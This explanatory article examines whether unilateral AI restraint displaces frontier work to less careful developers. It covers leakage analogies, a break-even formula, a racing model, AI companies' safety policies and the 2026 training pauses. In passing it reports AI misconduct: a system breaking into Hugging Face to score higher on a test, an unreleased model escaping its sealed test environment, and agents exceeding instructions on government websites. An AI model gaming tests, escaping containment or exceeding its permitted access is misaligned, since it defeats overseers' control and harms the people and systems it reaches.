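# Regulatory leakage in frontier AI: does restraint shift the work to less careful developers?

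## The argument and its premises

Regulatory leakage occurs when a rule restricts an activity for some people and the activity moves to others whom the rule does not cover. In the debate about artificial intelligence (AI), the activity is developing frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. A government can slow that work with a safety rule or a pause, and a company can slow it by choice. Such restraint is unilateral when it binds one company or country but not others. A common objection to unilateral restraint is that it defeats its own purpose, because less careful developers would do the work instead and put the world in more danger than before.

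Opponents of regulation use this argument, and AI companies, including Anthropic, use it to explain why they will not stop alone. People who want regulation also worry about leakage. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), written by 24 people from AI companies, universities and policy institutes, proposed safety standards, reporting duties and possibly licences for frontier developers. It listed "regulatory flight" among its uncertainties, since the rules could "prove counterproductive" if they gave companies a reason to move to places with lighter rules.

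The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, gives a broader version of the argument. He asks how long people alive today should want to wait for AI far more capable than any human, given that people will die of disease and old age during the wait, while haste risks catastrophe. He favours moving quickly towards the capability and then perhaps pausing briefly before full deployment. He also lists fourteen ways a pause could do harm. One is that the work may go underground or "shift towards less scrupulous actors or less cooperative states". Bostrom finds such dangers plausible but assigns no probability to any of them.

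The argument has four steps:

1. The restrained developer or country does less frontier work.
2. Others do some of that work instead.
3. Those others are less careful.
4. Total risk therefore rises.

The argument first assumes that regulation slows developers, which may not be true. A duty to report accidents, for example, may slow nobody, and then there is no work for others to pick up. A forum post, *Cruxes on US lead for some domestic AI regulation*, sorts policies by whether they slow developers. It favours American measures that don't affect speed, such as liability and the reporting of large training runs, and would avoid slowing the leading laboratories much. Its author would reconsider if foreign laboratories were further behind than they seem, or if the leading ones were less safe by comparison. A larger gap would make it harder for others to take up the work, and a smaller difference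 in safety would make it matter less if they did. The legal scholar Gilad Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, doubts that regulation slows developers, since clear rules reduce uncertainty and can attract investment.

The fourth step also depends on how much work moves and how much less careful the other developers are, so it does not follow from the first three alone.

### Where the word comes from

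The term "leakage" comes from climate policy. The *Fourth Assessment Report* (2007) of the IPCC, the United Nations' climate science panel, defines carbon leakage as the increase in carbon dioxide emissions outside the countries that take action, divided by the reduction inside them. If a country cuts 100 tonnes and emissions elsewhere rise by 20 as a result, leakage is 20%. This may happen because production moves to regions with weaker rules, or because lower demand in the countries that act pushes down the world price of fuel and other countries burn more. The glossary entry *leakage effect* from IPBES, the intergovernmental biodiversity body, applies the term at any level from a single project to a world region. That breadth suits AI, where the restrained party may be one company or a whole country.

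Bank regulators have the same problem. In the 1990s and 2000s the British regulator set capital requirements bank by bank, but it had no such power over the British branches of foreign banks. A capital requirement obliges a bank to fund a minimum share of its lending with its owners' money, and a higher requirement makes lending more expensive. In *Does Macro-Prudential Regulation Leak?* (2014), Aiyar, Calomiris and Wieladek found that regulated banks lent less when their requirements rose, while the foreign branches lent more, offsetting about a third of the reduction.

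*Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) applies the term "leakage" to AI. It argues that data-centre taxes give firms a reason to run their computation in another state or country, and recommends that jurisdictions adopt such taxes together to reduce the leakage. (In AI security, "leakage" has a different meaning, the escape of secrets or model files.) For frontier AI, the leakage rate is the share of the work given up under restraint that is done instead by others, including developers that move out of a rule's reach.

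### Three channels

Displacement, the movement of restrained work to unrestrained actors, can happen in three ways.

The developer itself may move. In an article on AI governance, the United Nations University describes developers who find safety audits too burdensome and take their work to a country with fewer restrictions. This is jurisdictional arbitrage, which means choosing where to locate work or sell products to fall under weaker rules. A company that moves takes its staff and habits with it, so it need not become reckless, and its care should fall by roughly as much as the rule had raised it.

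A rival may also take the developer's place without anyone relocating. If one company stops training larger models, its customers and investors can go to a competitor in the same city. Frontier work also needs compute (the processing power, mostly from specialised chips, used to train and run models), energy and skilled people, all of which are scarce. A company that buys less of these leaves more for its rivals, much as a country that burns less oil makes oil cheaper for other countries.

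Lastly, people and knowledge may move to other developers. Researchers who dislike a pause can resign and join a company that has not paused. Knowledge can also spread without anyone changing jobs, through published methods, openly released models and distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Anderljung and colleagues treat the rapid spread of models as one of the main difficulties in regulating them, and suggest that a licence to develop frontier models could require protection against theft.

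Climate research has a counterpart to this last channel, with the opposite effect. In *Carbon leakage in emissions trading systems*, Chen, Di Gregorio and Paavola (2026) describe how carbon prices encourage cleaner technology, which then spreads to countries without a carbon price and lowers emissions there too, so leakage through that channel is negative. In AI, the effect depends on whether what spreads is a better way to test models for dangerous behaviour, which would make rivals safer, or a cheaper way to train them, which would make rivals faster.

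The channels call for different remedies, as banking research shows. Aiyar, Calomiris and colleagues (2014) separated two sources of the extra lending in a companion paper, *Identifying channels of credit substitution when bank capital requirements are varied*. Some of it came from banking groups that shifted loans from a regulated subsidiary to their own unregulated branch, and the rest came from competitors winning business. Branches with a regulated sister company responded about twice as strongly as those without one. A regulator could stop the shifting within groups by making each foreign bank choose between a branch and a subsidiary, but only cooperation with foreign regulators would address competition from other banks.

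For AI, Anderljung and colleagues suggest rules that apply to the models people in a jurisdiction can use, wherever the developer built them. Because customers rarely move abroad to get a different model, a company that wants their business gains little by relocating. Such rules would not constrain a rival that can do without that market.

### The break-even condition

A simple calculation shows how much leakage it takes for restraint to backfire. It is an illustration, since nobody can measure AI risk in units like these. Suppose restraint removes x units of frontier work, and each unit carried a risk r_c when the careful developer did it. That takes away a risk of x·r_c. Others do a share λ of the work instead, where λ is the leakage rate, at a risk of r_l per unit. That adds λ·x·r_l. The net change is

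change in risk = x(λ·r_l − r_c)

and it is positive only if λ > r_c/r_l.

For example, if a careful developer gives up 100 units of work that each carry a risk of 1, it removes a risk of 100. If 30 of those units move to a rival whose risk is 2 per unit, they add back 60, so total risk falls by 40. If 70 units move, they add back 140, and total risk rises by 40. Total risk stays the same if 50 units move.

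| Rival's risk per unit, compared with the careful developer's | Leakage rate above which total risk rises |
|---|---|
| The same | 100% |
| 1.25 times | 80% |
| 2 times | 50% |
| 4 times | 25% |
| 10 times | 10% |

The argument therefore requires nearly all the work to move if the rival is only slightly riskier, but very little if the rival is ten times as risky. At the one-third leakage rate found for British bank lending, the rival would have to be more than three times as risky.

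Climate policy has the same two quantities. *Leakage in Climate Policy Discourse*, a brief from the American research institute Resources for the Future, considers a country that cuts its emissions by 100 tons while another adds 95. Global emissions still fall by 5 tons, although few politicians would want to defend the policy. It is fair to complain that such restraint achieves little for its cost, but this is a weaker claim than that restraint makes things worse. The institute also points out that judging how a factory's move abroad affects emissions requires comparing how much carbon each plant emits per unit of output. Likewise, the effect of moving an AI project abroad on risk can't be judged without comparing the care taken in both places.

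The leakage rate counts only work that others do because of the restraint. People often say that a rival will build the technology "anyway", which is different from saying that the rival will build it instead. If the rival would do the same work either way, restraint doesn't add to the rival's risk, so the leakage rate is zero and total risk falls. "Anyway" can still be a good objection, but it needs another premise, for instance that it matters who finishes first.

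The calculation also fits a pause better than a safety rule, because a rule makes the remaining work safer too. Suppose a developer does 1,000 units of work at a risk of 1 each. A rule leads it to give up 100 units and cuts the risk of the other 900 by a tenth, which lowers its total risk by 190. If a rival is twice as risky, overall risk rises only if more than 95 of the 100 units move to it. The break-even rate is therefore 95%, compared with 50% if the remaining work had become no safer.

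### What the formula leaves out

The formula adds up risk from all developers, as if each unit of work counted equally. Many people who worry about AI think most of the danger lies with whoever first builds a system past some threshold. On that view, the important quantity is the lead, meaning the time a follower needs to reach the leader's present capability. A developer six months ahead can pause for three months and still be first, but if it pauses for nine, its rival gets there first, even if the rival has done no extra work and the leakage rate is zero.

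Bostrom considers a leader that uses part of its lead to take extra precautions. He finds this a relatively attractive form of pause, even though it is unilateral, because it needs no new enforcement powers and ends by itself when a competitor catches up. But the pause would be short, since he puts present leads at a few months. He is more worried about leakage under an international ban with weak enforcement, where development would continue only in the least cooperative states and in secret programmes.

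A pause may also help by giving safety research more time. In Bostrom's basic model, the chance of catastrophe at launch falls by a fixed proportion for each year of safety work. If it starts at 20% and halves every year, it is 10% after one year and 5% after two. A pause that allows such progress lowers the risk of the work that follows, and if the developer shares its methods, rivals become safer too. The size of the gain depends on when the pause comes. Bostrom expects safety research to move fastest just after the dangerous system exists, when researchers can study it directly.

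Rivals also respond to what the leader does. A competitor might see the leader stop, conclude that the danger is real, and stop as well; Bostrom allows for this where the case for precautions is very clear. It might instead see a chance to win and speed up, in which case leakage could exceed 100%. A rival that depends on copying the leader might slow down because it has nothing new to copy. Rivals' level of care can change too. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) presents a model with two parties, the creator of a general-purpose AI and the specialists who adapt it. A weak safety rule on the specialists alone can backfire, while stronger rules on both can improve safety and performance together. The two parties are partners in a supply chain, so the result does not carry over directly to competitors, but it gives a reason to doubt that r_l stays fixed when the rules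 on someone else change.

### Careless rivals and hostile ones

The third premise is that the other developers are less careful. A less careful developer's work carries more risk of accident or misuse per unit of capability, because it tests less, guards its models poorly, or lets customers use them for harm. Many who use the argument instead fear that a hostile or authoritarian power will have AI that works perfectly well and will use it against them.

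Abiri quotes several examples of the second fear. At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, US Vice President J.D. Vance warned against excessive regulation and, in the same speech, against authoritarian regimes that use AI to strengthen their armies and surveillance. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, wrote to the US government that year about "a Chinese Communist Party determined to overtake us by 2030". Both express concern about authoritarian rivals rather than accidents.

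The fear that a rival is careless differs from the fear that it is hostile. If the rival adopted every safety practice the leader has, people who fear carelessness should be relieved, but those who fear hostility should be no happier, and perhaps less happy, because the rival's systems would now reliably do what its government wants. The two fears also call for different policies and evidence. Giving away safety research helps against a careless rival but may do nothing about a hostile one. Test results and security practices are evidence about carelessness, while assessing hostility requires a judgement about a government's aims.

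Bostrom's phrase about less scrupulous actors and less cooperative states covers both careless developers and uncooperative ones. A state that refuses to sign an agreement is uncooperative, but it may still test its models with care. A friendly company in an allied country may be careless. Some developers could be both, which is one reason the two traits are easy to confuse.

The break-even condition was designed for the fear that rivals are careless. It doesn't fit the fear that they are hostile as well, because that fear is mostly about who is ahead. The fear of hostility can also weaken the argument from carelessness. Abiri complains that governments and companies cite the race with a hostile power as a reason to drop safety oversight at home. If they drop it, the leader becomes less careful, which narrows the gap between leader and rival that the third premise depends on. Suppose the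 rival's risk per unit of work is 2 and the leader's rises from 1 to 1.6 because it is in a hurry. Restraining the leader would then backfire only if more than 80% of the work moved to the rival, up from 50%.

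## Why AI companies say they will not stop alone

In 2023 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, promised to pause development if it could not make its next models safe enough. It dropped the promise in February 2026, mainly because of what its competitors might do during a pause. Other companies' safety policies have similar clauses, based on the displacement argument applied to rivals in the same country.

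### Anthropic's pledge and its exceptions

The promise was part of the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic's voluntary framework for catastrophic risks. Anthropic defined levels of dangerous capability, such as the ability to help people make biological weapons, and set out the safeguards a model needed at each level. If the safeguards were not ready in time, the company would stop developing and deploying the model.

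*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, written by Williams and Freund for the research institute GovAI, describes how Anthropic widened an exception in its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) that let it loosen its restrictions in response to others' actions. In the first version, from 2023, Anthropic could do this only in an "extreme emergency", for example if a clearly bad actor was close to causing a global catastrophe and AI could help to stop it. The second version, from October 2024, also allowed it if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic said that it would then also press the US government to regulate.

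Version 3.0 removed the pledge itself. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which reached version 3.4 in July, argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, the companies with "the weakest protections would set the pace", and more careful ones could no longer do useful safety work. Anthropic removed the pledge in anticipation of this situation, which it says "has not yet arisen" but looks likely enough to prepare for.

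Anthropic predicts that if it stopped, its rivals would carry on as before and take the lead. It does not claim that they would do extra work because it had stopped, so the forecast is more about who leads than about leakage.

Anthropic (2026) also gave other reasons when it announced version 3.0. It admitted that its tests often could not settle whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so the company could no longer show that the risk was low, but the tests were too weak to show that it was high. Anthropic also said that the political climate had turned against regulation, and it doubted that one company could build some of the safeguards it had planned. The research organisation RAND says that a security standard meant to stop the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible". A company that cannot meet a standard by itself has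 a reason to want help from governments, whether or not its rivals are careless.

The same announcement contains some evidence against the displacement argument. Within months of Anthropic's first policy, OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks, and Williams and Freund count 11 companies that have done so since 2023. In this case rivals copied a company that had restrained itself, although a written framework is only a promise to be careful.

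### What Anthropic still promises

An appendix to the policy lists promises that depend on competitors. The main ones apply to "highly capable" models, which could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or could double the pace of AI progress. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay its own until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead. Anthropic also makes a conditional commitment, a promise of restraint that applies only if competitors also show restraint. If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models have contained the risk, it will match or exceed their safeguards, and will delay its own model for as long as that takes.

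Neither promise commits Anthropic to delay in a close race with a careless competitor, which is the case the displacement argument is about. Anthropic does say it would "strongly consider" pausing in cases the appendix leaves out, and Anthropic (2026) stressed in an April update that it remains free to pause whenever it sees fit.

The policy also limits how Anthropic may use the argument. The company might judge that AI systems like its own impose a high risk across the industry, but go ahead partly because rivals' systems would pose much of that risk anyway. It must then publish a report on what it knows about how its capabilities and safeguards compare with theirs, and how the comparison affected its decision. It would therefore have to offer evidence that its rivals are less careful. Its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, must both approve the report.

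### Similar clauses elsewhere

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework lets the company relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and check that it did not meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm. It would also have to keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

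Google DeepMind was vaguer in the 2025 versions of its Frontier Safety Framework. It recommended some safeguards to the whole industry, since they protect society only if all relevant developers adopt them, and warned that its own adoption might depend on what others did.

OpenAI's clause resembles Anthropic's old arrangement, in which the company started with strict safeguards and could lower them if a rival behaved badly. Google DeepMind's is closer to Anthropic's new one, in which the company adopts the stricter safeguards only once others do too. One company's use of its clause could also lead others to use theirs. If a careless company releases a dangerous model, a second may relax its safeguards to just above the first company's level, and a third can then cite both to justify relaxing its own.

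### For and against dropping the pledge

Williams and Freund first disliked version 3.0 and then came round to it. They had three objections to losing the pledge:

- Breaking it would have cost Anthropic its reputation and perhaps brought in regulators, so the company is now more likely to deploy a model with unacceptable risks.
- An actual pause would have been a credible warning to governments, and a report that calls the risk too high while defending deployment will not have the same effect.
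- Other companies may treat the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

They also argue that a company that blames a collective problem should push harder for regulation, which is the obvious cure.

In Anthropic's favour, they say that if it had kept the pledge, it could have either paused and fallen behind or used the exception for competitors, which would have given it a reason to describe its own contribution to the risk as small even when it wasn't. They prefer a company that is open about its limits to one that leaves in place a promise it won't follow. They also doubt that Anthropic would ever have paused, and they welcome its new reports on the risks of models it uses internally.

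The change also made some people trust Anthropic less. Williams and Freund report complaints that the company had let people believe the pledge was binding, although the pledge always had an exception for competitors. They understand why the critics now doubt the new promises too, but they largely accept Anthropic's reasons because they think the collective problem is real.

Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, defends staying in the race by arguing that a careful company can improve the others, which he calls a "Race to the Top". He asks people who join Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down, and he reports that those companies then take more interest in the practice. He concedes that this method works best for the leading company, and that being ahead also speeds up the field. The blogger Mowshowitz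 (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic is drawing its rivals into two races at once, one towards safety and one towards AI far beyond human ability. If even the best safety practices are inadequate, as Mowshowitz believes, the gains in safety do not justify speeding up the race towards such AI.

Amodei also writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. This fits the break-even condition. If care makes no difference, a rival's work is no riskier than Anthropic's, so stopping raises the overall risk only if others add more work than Anthropic gives up.

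### When every developer reasons this way

Each company may believe it is more careful than the others, and so conclude that it should keep going. The legal publication Lawfare calls this a collective action problem, in which all would be better off cooperating but each thinks it does better by defecting. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modeled the problem mathematically in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013).

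In the model, several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability x and chooses a level of care s between 0 and 1. Care slows a team down, so the team with the highest x − s wins. The winner's AI is safe with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Each team values its own safe success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between the teams. A team doesn't mind who wins if e is 0, but thinks a rival's safe success is as bad as a disaster if e is 1.

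Now take two teams that know each other's capability, with the leader ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses care s, the follower can win only by choosing less than s − Δ, which is worth almost s − Δ to it. If it lets the leader win, it gets s(1 − e). The follower will therefore cut its care and win whenever

s − Δ > s(1 − e), or equivalently s > Δ/e

To stay in front, the leader must keep its care at or below Δ/e.

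If the lead is 0.2 and the enmity 0.5, the leader chooses care of 0.4, and the chance of disaster is 60%. If the leader raises its care to 0.5 without any agreement, the follower overtakes it with care of just under 0.3, and the chance of disaster rises to about 70%. So in the model, as the companies argue, extra caution by the leader alone makes the outcome worse.

Both teams would still gain from an agreement to take full care. The leader would win with no risk of disaster, and the value of the race would rise from 0.4 to 1 for the leader and from 0.2 to 0.5 for the follower. But the agreement would need enforcement, because the follower could win by cutting its care to just under 0.8, and that win would be worth more to it than the 0.5 it gets by complying.

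In this model, the follower takes less care only because it is behind, and would behave like the leader if they changed places. Less enmity also helps. With the same lead and an enmity of 0.2, the leader can take full care. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman found that extra teams can increase the danger, as can better information about who is ahead, because a team that knows it is close behind has more reason to take risks.

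The model assumes that there is one race with one winner and that taking care always slows a team down. Amodei rejects the second assumption in his "race to the top" argument, because a reputation for care may help a company attract staff and customers. If that effect is large enough, the most careful team is also the fastest and the dilemma disappears.

### Are the rivals less careful?

A commenter on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) puts Anthropic's position in numbers. If things have about an 80% chance of going right when Anthropic builds the technology quickly, but only 60% when anyone else does, then stopping alone is a bad bet. On those figures a rival is twice as risky (a 40% chance of failure versus 20%), so restraint increases the overall risk if more than half the work moves to rivals. The figures are invented to illustrate the logic,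 and there is little evidence on how much developers really differ in care.

Anthropic admits in its appendix on competitors that it will often lack the information to tell which of its scenarios applies, and outsiders know even less. According to Williams and Freund, no other frontier company explains in a structured way why it decided to go ahead with its models, and Anthropic's reports rest largely on what it chooses to disclose.

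Safety incidents don't reliably show how careful a developer is. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that an AI system broke into the AI company Hugging Face in 2026 to score higher on a cybersecurity test, and that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the breach had forced OpenAI to pause its own training. Such an incident can suggest both weak controls and a careful response. A developer that reports no incidents may be safer, or may just disclose less.

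Tests of the companies' models could not show which companies are more careful either. A model's behaviour in a test may reflect its size or training method as much as its developer's attitude to safety. Such tests also do not measure whether a developer guards its models against theft, blocks dangerous requests or holds back a model that fails its tests. A low failure rate does not mean low danger, because a very capable model that rarely misbehaves may do more harm when it does.

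The effect of a pause also depends on which rival takes over the work. The companies closest behind are the most likely to do so, and they are not necessarily the most careless, though the argument usually refers to "rivals" in general. A pause that would backfire if a reckless company took over could still reduce total risk if a careful one did.

### The pauses of 2026

In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with catastrophic risks, asked all AI companies to pause large training runs for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed its letter, but no company paused. According to Lawfare, this was because none could be confident the others would follow.

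Two companies have since held back without waiting for the others. OpenAI paused frontier training in the summer of 2026 and shifted resources towards safety after an unreleased model escaped its sealed test environment, according to Heath (2026) in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*. It stopped training its latest models again in September, hours after disclosing that its agents had gone beyond their instructions on government websites. The company expected to have to "hit pause" again, according to KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*. Days later OpenAI held back a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Its head of safety systems told Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, that the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

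On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns from vast amounts of data. Amodei says that no incident prompted the delay, whereas OpenAI acted after things had gone wrong. Anthropic wanted time to improve the model's alignment and to protect its weights, the files that contain a trained model. Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical staff from capabilities work to projects such as alignment. As an experiment, the company will also wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it for research that makes later models more capable.

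Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, called the company's six-week training delay "very substantial" when American companies are rarely more than a few months apart (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). Forecasters at the AI Futures Project, which models the pace of AI development, think the effect is much smaller. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, estimates that the delay pushes back dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days because Anthropic's other research continues, though this is probably a slight underestimate.

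The 14-day wait could matter more. Lifland expects that if developers kept to it throughout a period of very rapid progress, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and of nearly all office work by about four weeks. Amodei has proposed a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days, which Lifland expects would delay the first milestone by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months.

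These estimates weaken the case against small unilateral steps. If six weeks of extra security work sets Anthropic back by only a few days, a rival has to be almost level to overtake it. But so short a delay also gives the world little extra time. One commenter under StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic had just finished a round of pretraining and would have moved on to later stages of training anyway, in which case it gave up even less.

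There is little sign so far that rivals have gained. OpenAI says that its September pause came "at a real competitive cost", and Amodei writes that Anthropic has at times given up revenue and large parts of its commercial lead. But a company can lose customers without any rival doing more frontier work. Showing displacement would require evidence that a competitor trained more, hired more or bought more compute because a developer paused, and neither company offers any. Two leading developers also slowed down in the same autumn, which makes it hard to separate cause from coincidence. OpenAI was not out of the competition for long, since it released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. Anthropic's delay has not ended, so it is too early to judge.

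### Coordination and the law

If fear of rivals keeps each company from stopping alone, an obvious remedy is for them to slow down together. *Coordinated Pausing* proposes that a developer pause certain work whenever its model fails a test for dangerous capabilities. Other developers are told of the danger and pause related work, and all resume only when they meet agreed safety thresholds. In the simplest version, the only pressure to comply comes from the public.

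By 2026 the companies were asking for something similar. Siddiqui (2026) reports in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that Altman discussed pausing voluntarily alongside rival laboratories at a staff meeting in September, although agreement looked difficult. In November he and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed shared limits on how capable AI may become relative to people, so that cautious companies are not left behind. Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that broke it. Without those details, the follower in the race model would be free to cheat.

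The US government took a first step in September 2026 with the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Amodei, whose company had already committed to do so, the accord encourages companies to give independent evaluators roughly the same access as employees. These evaluators could make an agreement easier to verify, since they would see whether a company that claims to have paused has done so, but their presence alone does not limit anyone's training.

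Antitrust law is a further obstacle. American law forbids competitors to agree to restrict output, and a joint pause could look like such an agreement. A safety motive may not be a defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned competitive bidding among its members, and rejected its argument that price competition would lead to unsafe work.

Antitrust law lets a company pause on its own, and it lets competitors lobby together for regulation. A legal duty to slow down would avoid the antitrust problem, because the companies would be obeying the government and not an agreement among themselves. It could also be enforced, unlike a voluntary pact. Amodei wants the government to be able to block the training or use of models that pose an unacceptable risk, and Lifland agrees. Such a law would remove much of the companies' fear of American rivals, but it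 would give developers a new reason to consider working elsewhere.

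## Whether regulation drives developers to laxer places

Companies have warned lawmakers in California and Europe that strict AI rules would drive developers away. The leading American developers have not moved, but the rules they have faced so far are mild. The best-known AI company that did move, the Chinese start-up Manus, left under pressure from the United States. The Chinese government later undid the company's sale to an American buyer.

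### Four kinds of arbitrage

People often count four different things as jurisdictional arbitrage:

- A developer moves its headquarters, staff and assets to another state or country.
- A developer stays where it is but trains its models in data centres elsewhere.
- A developer keeps a product out of a market whose rules it dislikes.
- Founders start a new company in one place because of the rules in another.

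Companies' responses to regulation do not all add to leakage. A company that keeps a new model out of Europe still builds the model and sells it to fewer people, so no frontier work has moved. Training models abroad does take work out of a rule's reach, even if the company's headquarters stay where they are. Leakage through new companies is the hardest to measure, because nobody can observe the start-ups that founders would have opened under different rules.

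A rule causes less leakage if it applies where a product is sold than if it applies where the product is built. Suppose a rule costs a developer $100 million a year, moving away would cost the equivalent of $60 million a year, and local customers bring in $500 million a year in profit. If the rule covers models built in the jurisdiction, the developer saves $40 million a year by moving. If it covers models sold there, moving saves nothing, and the developer can avoid the rule only by giving up the $500 million. Foreign rivals that sell in the same market must also comply, so they gain no advantage over local companies.

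A sales rule works best in a large market. If local customers brought in only $50 million, the developer in this example would do better to stop serving them. A sales rule can also fail to cover dangers that arise before a sale, such as theft of the model or its use inside the company. Lawmakers can address some of these by making permission to sell depend on how the developer trained and guarded the model.

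### Could a frontier company leave the United States?

Redwood Research's *Frontier AI companies probably can't leave the US* argues that the president could easily stop a frontier company from going abroad, and probably would. The argument concerns a company that wants to escape the US government's power altogether. Such a company would have to take its chips, staff, money and models with it, because the government could still put pressure on it through any American cloud provider it used.

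Under US export law, carrying a controlled chip out of the country counts as an export even if the company keeps it, and the president can tighten the rules without Congress. Smugglers often move a few thousand chips at a time, but a frontier company would need to move millions out of data centres that the government can easily watch.

The president could use the International Emergency Economic Powers Act to block transfers of money and model weights. The act lets the president freeze assets and block transactions that involve foreign interests if there is an "unusual and extraordinary threat" from abroad. Redwood Research expects the loss of frontier AI to another country would qualify. Executives who defied an order under the act could go to prison.

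The company could instead abandon its American assets and start again, but Redwood Research thinks it would then fall behind unless it was already far ahead of everyone else. Microsoft, Amazon and Google, the main suppliers of data centres, have almost all their AI data centres in the United States. The company would also struggle to buy new chips, because the American government could threaten to cut chipmakers off from American equipment and software. It would lose its American investors and any bank that wants to do business in the country.

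There is little evidence on where the compute is located. Redwood Research found no good estimates of how each frontier company's compute is spread across countries, and relies partly on where companies plan to build.

The argument also depends on the president wanting to block the move. Redwood Research gives good reasons to expect this, including bipartisan support for keeping America's lead in AI, and thinks the government would resist even a move to an ally. But the president can choose not to use these powers. A president who disliked a safety law might let a company leave, or cite its threat to leave as a reason to repeal the law.

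Export controls also don't stop a company from moving from California to Texas, the kind of move state lawmakers worry about. They don't stop foreign rivals from growing either. Researchers can resign and join a company abroad, and investors can fund one. Redwood Research doubts that the knowledge in people's heads would be enough to compete with American companies, but over several years a foreign industry could grow without any American company leaving.

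The case is therefore strongest for a federal rule that the president supports. Such a rule would probably cause little leakage through relocation, and most of the risk would come from competitors already outside the country.

### What companies threatened and what they did

California's SB 1047, a bill from 2024, would have required developers of the most powerful models to test them for safety, keep the ability to shut them down and undergo yearly outside audits. OpenAI (2024) wrote to the bill's author, State Senator Scott Wiener, that the bill would lead engineers and entrepreneurs to "leave the state in search of greater opportunity elsewhere". The letter also quoted Representative Zoe Lofgren, who saw a risk that companies would incorporate elsewhere or not release their models in California. OpenAI did not say that it would itself leave, and it asked for federal rules instead.

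Wiener replied that the bill would cover any company doing business in California, wherever it had its headquarters, according to Fortune (2024). If so, a company could not have avoided the bill by incorporating elsewhere, although it might have done so by withholding its models from California. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, so nobody found out whether companies would have left.

California passed a milder law, SB 53, in 2025. It requires frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, and it protects whistleblowers. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* explains that the law covers companies that "trained or initiated the training" of a frontier model, wherever they are based. The main duties took effect in January 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic are still headquartered in San Francisco, and both have released new frontier models since then.

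OpenAI had already softened its tone before SB 53 passed. In August 2025, it asked California to align its rules with the European Union's Code of Practice for AI developers, which the company had just promised to sign, and said the code already contained many of the requirements California was considering (OpenAI, 2025). A company that must meet a rule in Europe anyway has less reason to leave California over a similar one.

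Other states have followed California. New York passed its RAISE Act in 2025, and in 2026 Illinois passed the first American law to require outside safety audits, according to *Lawmakers Behind State AI Safety Laws Call For Industry-Wide AI Safety Pact*, from Senator Scott Wiener's office. Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026) points out that all three states let developers meet some duties by complying with equivalent federal standards. Once Congress passes such standards, this should make it cheaper to operate under several sets of rules.

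These outcomes count against the claim that any serious AI law will drive all developers out of a state. They are weak evidence about a pause, because the laws in force demand much less. Moses (2026) notes in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* that California has no safety standard that a model must meet before release. A company may accept paperwork but leave if a state forbids its next training run. California may soon provide a harder test, since Newsom ordered agencies in September 2026 to study compulsory outside checks and emergency shutdown.

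OpenAI's Sam Altman said in May 2023 that the company would try to comply with the EU's planned AI Act but would stop operating in the EU if it could not, then said within days that it had no plans to leave. The act's duties for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, after OpenAI had promised to sign the accompanying code of practice. Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold report that Meta and Apple, however, delayed or avoided launching their latest AI models in Europe, citing legal uncertainty. European customers got these models late or not at all, but frontier work continued elsewhere as before.

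### How the threat of exit works

Companies' threats to leave a market can weaken regulation even if no company leaves. Lancieri and colleagues describe regulation as a game in which a government decides whether to make a rule and companies then comply with it or evade it. If they evade it, the government can tolerate this or enforce the rule more strictly, for instance by extending it to foreign companies whose products affect its citizens. Companies can then withdraw from the market. A government that expects them to withdraw may start with a weaker rule or none.

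Companies' past threats to leave are hard to interpret. If few companies left, the threats may have been bluffs, or lawmakers may have removed the provisions that would have driven companies out. Laws that companies can accept are also more likely to pass.

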